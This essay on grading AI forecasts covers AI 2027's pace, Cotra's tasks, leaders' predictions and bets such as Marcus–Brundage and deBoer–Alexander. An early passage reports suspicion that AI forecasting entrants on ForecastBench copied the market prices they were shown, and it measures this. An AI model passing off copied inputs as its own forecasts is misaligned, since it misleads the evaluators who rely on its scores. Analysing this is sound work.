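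Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the current price for each market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested how much the entrants' forecasts add to the information in the market price. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters appeared to beat it, by small and similar margins. With so many entrants, one or two could do this by luck, but the institute had singled out Cassi's system before Dominus ran the test. Copying therefore can't easily explain how the best system matched the superforecasters, though it may explain much of what the other systems achieved.

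Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by giving its professional forecasters and AI systems the same new questions each season. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the top ten bots by 20 points per question. The margin was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, too small to distinguish from zero (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Professionals still took the top four individual places. These results support near parity between professionals and bots, at least on questions that resolve within a season, and make Good Judgment's objection to the old baseline less important.

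An AI system also won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on the system. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions, on subjects such as the price of oil, covered only about the next four months.

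AI forecasting systems can't yet settle the argument about AI's future, because they share the human forecasters' blind spot. They too gave a Millennium Prize solution about a 5% chance in 2026. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that asking a system to adopt a fast-progress view doesn't help, because it just raises all its estimates about AI without working out what the view implies. No one has measured how well AI forecasts decades ahead. One way to test this would be to remove an AI's knowledge of recent history and have it forecast years that have already passed.

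## How scenarios and individual predictions have been graded

Survey forecasts are fairly easy to score because each question has one answer and each person gives a number. Scenarios are harder to score. AI 2027, for example, contains dozens of linked claims, mostly without probabilities, and its authors never expected all of them to come true. Marking each claim true or false would also lose useful information, such as whether a failed prediction was a month or ten years early.

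### The pace of AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo instead grade the scenario by its pace. They wrote a detailed path with dates, waited, and checked whether the world was roughly following it. They judged that it was, so they estimated how fast it was moving compared with the story and adjusted the later dates. A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they take twice as long. For a milestone that the scenario puts *m* months after publication,

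expected months after publication = *m* / pace

AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence that lasts from the start to the end of 2027, or from about 21 to 33 months after publication. In February 2026, its authors estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the takeoff would start about 32 months after publication and end after about 51, in mid-2029.

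The figures are higher when all 15 single predictions are counted equally, with a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average the categories, so that computing power wouldn't dominate the result. This seems right, since they are much less sure how capable a given amount of computing power will make AI than how much companies will have. The table applies the formula to each grade, including the range of 70% to 90% that the AI Futures Project gave in August.

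| Grade | Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario as written | 1 | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| February, average of categories | 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| February, mean of single predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| February, median of single predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| August, low end | 0.7 | October 2027 | March 2029 |
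| August, high end | 0.9 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| Time horizons only, against the published graph | 0.66 | November 2027 | June 2029 |
| Time horizons only, against the model's own curve | 1.04 | December 2026 | November 2027 |

The two grades for time horizons differ because the graph that the authors publicized was steeper than their model's typical output. METR's 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model. The first figure is a better test of what the authors told the public, and the second is a better test of the model.

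All these dates assume the pace stays constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, and once they allowed for this, the takeoff in their February estimate ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Several predictions clearly failed. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The scenario also had a company reaching a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, but OpenAI reached it in October. The fictional OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, while the authors estimated that the real leader was at most two months ahead. They also doubted that anyone had trained a model with much more computing power than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

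AI's effect on the speed of software research also fell behind, but for a different reason. The authors lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was close to what they had originally assumed for the start. A slow measured pace can therefore result from a wrong starting point as well as from slow growth. For example, suppose a scenario starts with a speedup of 1.2x, while the real figure rises from 1.05x to 1.2x over nine months. The measured pace is then zero, although AI's contribution has quadrupled from 5% to 20%.

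The higher grade in August doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress sped up, because the list of predictions had changed. The AI Futures Project had dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one about SWE-bench, and its computing predictions for late 2025. It said its biggest error was about public concern, since the poll it had chosen showed no rise in the share of Americans naming AI as a top problem. It also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort, which happens in the story in mid-2026.

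The scenario's revenue marker for the end of 2026 looks close to being met, but its marker for time horizons looks far off. The leading company was to reach $55 billion in annualized revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together had $100 billion by July, so the larger of them had at least $50 billion. A central path from the 2025 model also has an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by December. METR measured 3.1 hours in May, so reaching three weeks would take more than five doublings in under eight months. A doubling had recently taken about four months.

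A good grade for the scenario's early predictions is also weak evidence about the takeoff. The scenario describes AI agents in 2025 that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, which many people who expect no takeoff would also have predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

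### Ajeya Cotra's ten tasks

Predictions with probabilities are easier to score. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra chose five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones she put at about 20%. She reviewed the predictions on August 13 in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

| Area | Task at 80% | Done? | Task at 20% | Done? |
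|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Yes | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | No |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | No |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Not quite | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | No |
| Game design | Make a passable visual novel with two hours of play | Probably | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | No |
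| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO | Yes | Write a paper worthy of a top journal from scratch | "In spirit" |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities imply five successes by December 31, four from the first list and one from the second. About 60% of the time had passed by August 13, so a steady rate would have produced three by then. Whether AI was ahead of her forecast depends on whether the visual novel and the mathematics paper count as successes, and Cotra made both judgment calls herself. AI had completed four tasks if both count, a third more than expected, and two if neither does, a third fewer.

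The mathematics prediction was harder to grade. By August, AI had found computer-checked answers to more than a dozen open questions, but readers on X doubted that it could explain its research well enough to write the paper alone. Anders Hansen's team later found a mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof, which suggests that those doubts were reasonable.

The standard for one task also changed. In January, AI had to match a top player's win rate at Slay the Spire 2 after "some time to learn the game". The August post specified a top player who had played for 50 hours. The change didn't affect the result, because the AI agents Cotra looked at had won none of their 21 games at a difficulty two levels above the easiest.

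If one more task from the first list succeeds by the end of the year and none from the second does, Cotra's average Brier score will be 0.16, which is the score she should expect if her probabilities were right. Her forecasts can therefore turn out to be well calibrated even if AI is ahead of schedule in August.

Some of Cotra's forecasts of measurable quantities have been too low. By early March, her median forecast of 24 hours for the year's longest 50% time horizon already looked too low. For 2025, she overestimated AI's scores on most benchmarks but badly underestimated revenue, predicting $17 billion when the actual figure was $30.5 billion (Planned Obsolescence).

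She doesn't think the early successes automatically justify raising the probabilities of larger milestones, such as the 10% she gave to nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026. She chose the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

### Two long records without probabilities

The annual State of AI Report (2026) has a much longer record. Each edition contains up to ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades them. Of the 69 graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, for a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

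The 48% score is hard to judge because the authors gave no probabilities. Someone who said "no" to all 69 predictions would have been fully right 36 times, three more than the authors. But many of the predictions were about unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing. If such events typically happen one time in five, choosing a set in which nearly half happened takes skill.

The authors did best on companies' products and behavior, scoring 75% with half credit included, and worst on geopolitics and investment, at 38% each. They say their misses were mostly about timing. For example, in 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They marked the prediction wrong in 2024, but it later came true.

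The authors also decide what counts as partly right. They gave that verdict to five of their ten predictions from 2025, compared with about one in seven in earlier years. Only two of the ten were fully right, but counting each partly right prediction as half a success raises the success rate from 20% to 45%. The authors publish a reason for every verdict, so readers can at least check whether the grading was too generous.

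Rodney Brooks has kept the same set of predictions since January 1, 2018. Most say "no earlier than" a certain year, some say "by" a certain year, and a few say "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that the predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. He had expected that by 2025 people would be using a conversational AI that kept track of long-term context, and he counted that as a miss.

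A "no earlier than" prediction is right if the event happens late or never happens. Brooks said in 2018 that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so he is right, although he now calls his date "probably wildly optimistic". He gets the same mark as someone who had predicted the true share, because forecasters lose marks on this kind of prediction only if they expect too little progress.

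In mid-2026, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, graded seven predictions before their dates had arrived. He marked six as correct and conceded that the seventh, that suborbital tourist flights would be running more than once a week by 2026, had been too optimistic. That leaves 19 predictions open, none dated before 2030. One of the six was that driverless taxis wouldn't be operating in 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He also made the test harder by counting taxis that remote staff can help, though in 2018 he had meant fully driverless ones. The early verdicts are probably right, but a forecaster who closes questions early leaves no chance for later events to change the grades.

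Elsewhere, he has a category called "hemming and hawing" for events that seem to have happened earlier than he predicted, but in a form he thinks falls short of what companies originally promised. Waymo's reliance on human helpers is one such shortfall. It is reasonable to distinguish what was promised from what was delivered, but someone could use that distinction to excuse nearly any missed prediction.

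Brooks's record is good evidence that robots and vehicles reach customers more slowly than companies say, but it offers almost no evidence about the dispute over AI research, because his 2018 list included nothing about writing software or proving theorems. He did predict that a "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published the ideas behind it. Large language models fit both parts of that prediction, though he did not know in 2018 that they would be the next big thing.

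### Amodei and 90% of the code

Company leaders rarely publish probabilities or scorecards, so others have to grade what they say in interviews. One of the most disputed examples is Dario Amodei's prediction on March 10, 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" and "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" in 12 months. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

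The first part had a deadline of September 2025, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took it to be "all the code produced", and a photo caption there turned his "may" about the following year into "will". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), published in October, chose what it considered a more charitable reading, in which he meant only Anthropic. After the deadline, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade the forecast for the whole industry, and Claude gave it an F. The possible readings lead to very different numbers:

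| Which code | Share written by AI in fall 2025 | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| All code | About 40% | Claude, in The Information |
| All code that reaches production | 20% to 25% | Claude, in The Information |
| Code that Anthropic added to its shared codebases | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |
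| Code added by some Anthropic teams | About 90% | Redwood Research |

That fall, Amodei told Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". Many articles reported only the first answer. Redwood Research blamed Amodei more than the journalists, because he hadn't clearly corrected the claim and had an incentive to make AI progress look fast.

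The forecast came true at Anthropic, but late. In January, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny hadn't written any code himself for more than two months, but as the head of Claude Code he is not a typical engineer. The first firm figure for the whole company comes from an October 2026 securities filing, which Infobae reported under the headline "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September". Anthropic therefore passed 90% between seven and 18 months after Amodei spoke, compared with Redwood Research's guess of nine to 15 months.

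Redwood Research also estimated how much the missed prediction should count against Amodei. If "three to six months" meant a median of 4.5 months, he was giving roughly a 65% chance of success within six months and a 35% chance of failure. Someone who gave failure an 80% chance would have assigned the actual outcome 2.3 times the probability he did. By the likelihood-ratio test, this is modest evidence for the other person's view, about as strong as the IMO gold medal was for Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's.

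Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* calls Dario Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code "false in the relevant sense" and says that lines of code aren't a relevant measure. Redwood Research similarly thought that AI could write 90% of Anthropic's code while making its engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. In September 2025, Amodei complained that people thought he had been wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. He had never predicted that it would, but that was the outcome many people cared about.

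### Musk's moving date

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, made a broader prediction in April 2024. He told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2024). Taylor judged this "mostly false" but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. At the end of 2025, the best AI that METR had tested still failed about half of programming tasks that take a person five hours, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's prediction.

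Musk based his forecast on the growth of AI hardware. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces his full remark, in which he said that the amount of AI hardware coming into use was growing at least tenfold a year. At that rate, it would have grown about 50-fold by the end of 2025, whereas Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5-fold a year for new chips implies only about fivefold growth. An error that large in the main input would have been enough to make the forecast wrong, though Musk may also have been wrong about how computing power turns into intelligence.

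On August 31, 2026, Musk wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital "at a superhuman level" by the end of 2027. He was replying to Guillermo Rauch, head of the software company Vercel, who had been discussing AI agents, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline* (2026). Marcus says that Musk had essentially just pushed back the date of an earlier prediction. Between those two predictions, Taylor records, Musk said in 2025 that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". By late September 2026, his date for AI to outperform people in all fields was the end of 2027 or 2028, according to Mehta's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026).

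Marcus is right about the pattern. In April 2024 Musk's predicted date was about 21 months away, and in August 2026 it was still 16 months away. But the newer prediction leaves out physical work and requires AI to be superhuman at every digital task, which is a clearer and in some ways stricter standard than being "smarter". AI had also improved a great deal by then. A repeated forecast can become more plausible even if its earlier versions failed, so the 2024 miss is a reason to distrust Musk's dates but doesn't show how likely the new one is.

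### Are leaders usually too early?

Amodei's miss fits Todd's rule of thumb that something a leader expects in six months takes six to 18, although these examples seem to conflict with Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The same rule would give Musk's original 21-month forecast until the middle of 2029. Such a lenient rule makes it easy for a leader to seem only slightly too optimistic, especially on longer forecasts.

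Part of the conflict comes from how graders choose predictions. Todd compared groups on their forecasts of AI progress. Taylor collected notable predictions from many people and found that most of those about 2025 were overestimates. But Taylor warned that people who make bold claims about the near future tend to expect rapid progress. A leader's most quoted forecast is also likely to be among the most extreme. Comparing leaders fairly with other forecasters would require asking them all the same questions at the same time, as LEAP does with its panels.

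Leaders also move their predicted dates both earlier and later. In a September 2026 interview, Sam Altman said he now thought AI might be on a short path to superintelligence, which he hadn't thought a year earlier. Marcus criticizes the interview as too soft. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said AI had improved about as fast as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two".

An error of a year or two would matter a lot for Anthropic's biggest forecast. In 2025, the company said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on complex tasks for days or weeks. AI's proofs in mathematics meet part of that description, but the forecast covers most other disciplines too. In October 2025, Redwood Research worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit its forecast was wrong if the date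 passed without such a system, and suggested that the company make clear predictions for the next three to 12 months.

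## What bets on AI progress reveal

Company leaders such as Amodei and Musk lose little when a prediction fails, and a bold one can attract attention and investors in the meantime. A bet makes whoever is wrong pay, and the economist Alex Tabarrok has called it "a tax on bullshit". In *Could Gambling Save Science?* (1995), Robin Hanson, also an economist, argued that researchers should bet on disputed questions, because people who stand to lose money are more careful about what they claim.

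The odds that people accept also put a limit on what they can believe, if money is all they care about. The break-even probability is the one at which a bet has zero expected gain:

break-even probability = amount risked / (amount risked + possible winnings)

Someone who risks $100 to win $300 if an event happens breaks even when its probability is 25%, so accepting the bet suggests that they think the event is more likely than that. It doesn't show how much more likely, because someone who put the probability at 26% would accept, and so would someone who put it at 90%. The opponent, who risks $300 to win $100, only has to think the probability is below 25%. Two people can therefore make a large bet while disagreeing by a couple of percentage points.

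### The Marcus–Brundage bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years. They bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses; if it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

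Brundage breaks even on average if his chance of winning is 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. Marcus only had to think the chance was lower than that, so he could have accepted the bet even if he expected AI to do eight of the tasks. The two men later added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. An early forecast by 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. If that was right, he would lose about $16,000 on average.

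However, both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so Brundage will be $20,000 poorer and Marcus $2,000 poorer. The winner only decides where the $22,000 goes. If Brundage would have given his stake away anyway, his break-even probability is still 91%, because a 91% chance of directing $22,000 is worth as much as certainly directing $20,000. But if the two men would pick similar charities, the loser gives up almost nothing except reputation. They say they wanted to contribute to public discussion, and the promise suits that purpose better than it suits penalizing careless claims.

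### How many of the ten tasks AI can do

On September 6, 2026, three days after OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra, Marcus estimated that the model might meet one or two of the ten criteria, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). He was responding to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who had declared that AGI had arrived. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's 2025 prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year.

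The bet is easier for AI than a test of one released model. It rules out using ten completely separate systems but allows some tailoring to each task. Marcus and Brundage will together choose judges, who will decide whether a task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, even if nobody has done it yet. Nobody has run most of these tests, so the table gives rough verdicts by that standard.

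| Task | Evidence by December 2026 | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including the jokes and plot twists | Models still misread images that are easy for people | Unclear |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Models handle long texts well, and the task needs no vision | Probably |
| Write obituaries as good as the New York Times', with no invented facts | Software can check facts against sources, but AI's prose is weak | Unclear |
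| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Near-perfect scores on one set of unfamiliar games | Close |
| Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases | A program can look up every case | Probably |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | AI writes much longer programs, but it is hard to show that one has no bugs | Unclear |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books almost unaided | People did much of the work on the prizewinners that used AI | No |
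| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays almost unaided | No known example | No |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries almost unaided | Solutions to famous problems in mathematics | Arguable |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Very long computer-checked proofs | Probably |

Three tasks look feasible, and a generous panel might add two more. So Marcus's count was probably too low, though he made it before OpenAI's October results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

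For the video game task, the best evidence is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Diario TI reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that OpenAI had adapted for it and 62.7% with the standard one. The bet allows some tailoring, so the higher score is relevant. But the puzzle games are small worlds with fixed rules and goals, while the bet covers "almost any" new game. The AI agents Cotra looked at lost all 21 of their Slay the Spire 2 games, though the bet only requires AI to master the basics.

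The proof task has become more precise since Marcus and Brundage first wrote it. AI must now convert the proofs in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into formal proofs, and it has to get all 20 right. The papers rely only on results already in existing libraries. An AI that succeeds with 97% of such papers has only a 54% chance of a perfect score, and it would need a success rate of 99.5% to raise that chance to about 90%. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, which shows great skill with formal proofs. But Hansen's team found a mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof. This is a reason for doubt, because the bet asks for a translation of a particular argument, and a different proof of the same theorem might not count.

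OpenAI's October release included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz says in *AI #189* that the solutions took an average of three hours of computing each, which leaves little room for human guidance. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science here and whether answering an old question shifts a paradigm. A discovery in biology or physics would be easier to judge. In October, 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, and Mowshowitz thought in *AI #191* that the share should have been above 95%.

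Books and screenplays are the biggest obstacles for Brundage. James Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists prizes won with AI's help, but most of the works involved a lot of human writing or selection. In one Japanese contest in 2026, three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. The author of the top story apparently used it only to name a fictional disease, though, and another winner extensively rewrote ChatGPT's draft. Journalists who won Pulitzers that year mainly used AI to search documents, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*. In November, Mowshowitz still called AI "remarkably bad" at writing.

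If AI fails at both, it has to succeed at all eight of the other tasks. If the tasks were independent and AI had a 90% chance on each, it would succeed at all eight only 43% of the time. For Brundage to break even, the chance on each would have to be almost 99%. The true chance of succeeding at all eight is somewhat higher than this calculation gives, because a model good enough for one task is more likely to be good enough for the others. Marcus is still the favorite, even if AI can already do several more of the tasks than he has counted. He could also win after AI has automated most of its own research, because the bet includes tasks that such research doesn't require, such as writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay.

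### A bet on 15% growth

A bet from August 2026 concerns the economy instead. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, Benjamin Moll (2026) records the terms that he and four other people agreed to on X. The fast-growth side wins if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% over any one-year period up to the end of 2033. At that rate, it would double in five years. Economists expect far slower growth, even if AI progresses rapidly.

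| Expects fast growth | Stake | Expects no such growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, a philosopher | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll, an economist | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The total stakes are $60,000 against $240,000, so the break-even probability is 20%. Tabarrok thought the disagreement was genuine, and he sided with Moll in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

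The terms guard against several ways the result could mislead. Growth is measured from the highest level that output per person had reached at least a year earlier. If output per person fell by 10% in a recession and then rose by 20%, it would be only 8% above the old peak, and the bet would continue. The data come from a named US Bureau of Economic Analysis series. If the result is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the bureau's third estimate, and later revisions won't reopen the bet.

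They also agreed to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. Under this rule, the fast-growth side would win if a disaster killed half the population but cut output by only a third, because output per person would rise by 33%.

The bet is a commitment of honor, with no money set aside, so nobody loses seven years of investment returns, but the winners may not get paid. If MacAskill thought there was a 10% chance that Moll wouldn't pay, his break-even probability would rise from 20% to about 22%. The risk matters more to Albanie and Cohen, because Ho would owe them $200,000 at the same time.

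### When a dollar is worth less

The 20% figure assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the bettors whether or not the boom happens. The stakes rise with consumer prices, so inflation isn't the problem. But if AI made everyone several times richer, an extra $40,000 would change MacAskill's life less than it would today. Let *k* be the value of a dollar in a boom compared with a dollar without one. At four-to-one odds,

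break-even probability = 1 / (1 + 4*k*)

| Value of a dollar in a boom (*k*) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 50% |

If a dollar would be worth half as much in a boom, someone betting on fast growth should accept only if they think the boom is at least 33% likely. Someone betting against it could accept while thinking it 30% likely, because they would have to pay only in a boom, when they would need the money less. The effect depends on the size of the boom. If the value of a dollar falls in proportion to the rise in income, a rise of exactly 15% moves the break-even probability only from 20% to 22%. Incomes would have to quadruple to move it to 50%.

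A dollar can also be worth more in a boom. Someone who expected to lose their job to AI in a boom might want $40,000 most then. They could sensibly bet on explosive growth while thinking it only 15% likely, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. A skeptic who owns a lot of shares is protected when betting against explosive growth, because the shares will probably rise if the economy booms, and the skeptic can pay what they owe out of the gains. Hedges like these make a person's beliefs harder to infer from their bets.

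MacAskill's $40,000 would go to a charity of Moll's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks. The charity might do much less good with the money after the boom had started than before it.

Economists and philosophers have often tried to work out people's probabilities from their choices alone, using bets so that they don't have to ask. In *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?* (2017), the philosopher Jean Baccelli argues that this fails when the value of money depends on which event happens. In the table, someone at 11% with a *k* of 2 accepts and refuses the same odds as someone at 33% with a *k* of 0.5. Offering other odds doesn't distinguish them, because each person's break-even point shifts in the same way. Separating belief from the value of money takes information from outside their choices, and the simplest way to get it is to ask them for their probabilities.

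### Seventeen conditions at once

In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, the writer Freddie deBoer says he will consider evidence of what AI does now, "not speculative predictions" about its future. He argues that the date Amodei gave for AI writing 90% of code passed without the prediction coming true, and points out that Amodei has a large financial interest in people believing that AGI is near.

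That is a good reason to discount Amodei's forecasts, but nobody can avoid forecasting. A student choosing a profession or a government planning power plants has to assume something about the 2030s. deBoer says the safest assumption is that "tomorrow will be mostly like today". That is also a prediction, and a respectable one, since the no-change rule did well in XPT, although it did badly on AI's abilities.

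In February 2026, deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" on February 14, 2029. He set 17 conditions, all of which must be true on that date for him to win. For example, unemployment can't exceed 18%, output can't have fallen more than 30% or risen more than 35% since February 2026, and no occupational category can have lost half its jobs.

Each of the 17 conditions seems easy to meet, but deBoer loses if even one fails. If each has a 97% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.97¹⁷, or only about 60%. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, also gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, and so did traders in *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold.

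The conditions aren't really independent. In a separate market, Manifold traders gave most of them between 87% and 92%, and gave 71% to the one about occupational categories. If the other sixteen were each at 90% and all were independent, deBoer's chance of winning would be only 13%. His chance can't be higher than 71%, the figure for the least likely condition. A price of 60% is near that upper limit, which makes sense if traders think one big disruption would break many conditions together.

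The weakest condition is also the vaguest, because an "occupational category" could mean a broad group such as health care support or a single job. Commenters on Manifold thought that half of all interpreting and translating jobs might disappear while the rest of the economy was fine. Alexander would then win on a technicality, even though deBoer had been right about the economy.

Most of the other limits are so wide that deBoer could win during an upheaval. Unemployment of 17% would count as normal. In a comment on Kling's post, he explained that unemployment had reached about 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and he didn't want to lose because of another such shock. Growth is more tightly limited. The limit on output alone would allow growth of 10.5% a year, but deBoer would also lose if labor productivity rose by more than 20% over the three years. Unless people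 worked more hours, output therefore couldn't grow by much more than 6% a year without him losing.

In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, Vasco Grilo (2025) chose a much lower limit, betting that US unemployment in 2027 would be below 8%. That makes the bet more sensitive to AI, but an ordinary recession could also cost him the money. Thomas Kwa, a co-author of METR's time-horizon paper, said he would probably take Grilo's side. He thought that even if AGI arrived, most people who lost their jobs could find others during the boom, because robots wouldn't be good enough yet. Someone can therefore expect very fast AI progress and still bet against high unemployment.

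Alexander declined to bet on 2029, the date deBoer proposed, but offered to make the same bet for 2036. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes him as saying that his median for AGI was "more like early 2030s" and that effects this large might take a few years longer. This fits his published forecasts, so his refusal isn't a sign that he doubts them.

The two men would have to rewrite the terms for 2036, though. Over ten years, growth of only about 3% a year would take output more than 35% above its starting level, and Alexander would win even if AI had added nothing to growth. A longer bet also leaves more time for wars and pandemics. If such shocks have a 3% chance each year of breaking one of the conditions, the total risk is 9% over three years and 26% over ten. Kling thought many or all of the conditions would fail within six or eight years,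 so he could back deBoer for 2029 and still disagree with him about AI.

### Two early bets on benchmarks and exams

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (April 2022), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study trends in AI, challenged people who thought dangerously powerful AI might be three to seven years away to a bet. They listed seven milestones, including scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU and above 90% on MATH, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a training run worth $1 billion, and a robot that could handle the dishes. They offered even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026, or three-to-one odds in their own favor for 2030.

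Two people accepted. One bet $500 at even odds, with a 2026 deadline. The other, Nathan Helm-Burger, risked $1,500 to win $500, with a 2030 deadline, so he needed a 75% chance of winning to break even on average. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, years before either deadline.

Barnett told readers that he expected to lose the 2030 bet he had offered. He was risking $500 to win $1,500, so he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, and he thought he had a little more than that. Many readers had misunderstood the offer. Some thought he must secretly expect AGI soon, because he was risking money on milestones that seemed likely to arrive.

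The offer also didn't clearly conflict with the views of the people it was aimed at. They had put the chance of dangerous AI within seven years above 30%, and someone who gives it a 30% chance should refuse to bet on it at even odds. Barnett answered that his milestones fell far short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. His answer is reasonable, but someone who took short timelines seriously could still disagree about particular milestones. One such person said that an AI could become very dangerous by writing software long before it could drive a car or put away dishes.

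Barnett later wrote that his predictions had been poor even for someone who expected slow progress. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a set of hard competition problems. Making the bet gave him a reason to look at the problems himself, and he then estimated that about 80% of them needed only standard methods. The best earlier score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model, so a big improvement should have been easy to foresee.

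By the time he conceded, he had moved his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. That was still much later than the dates he had bet against. He thought there was a large gap between AI doing well on tests and AI changing the economy.

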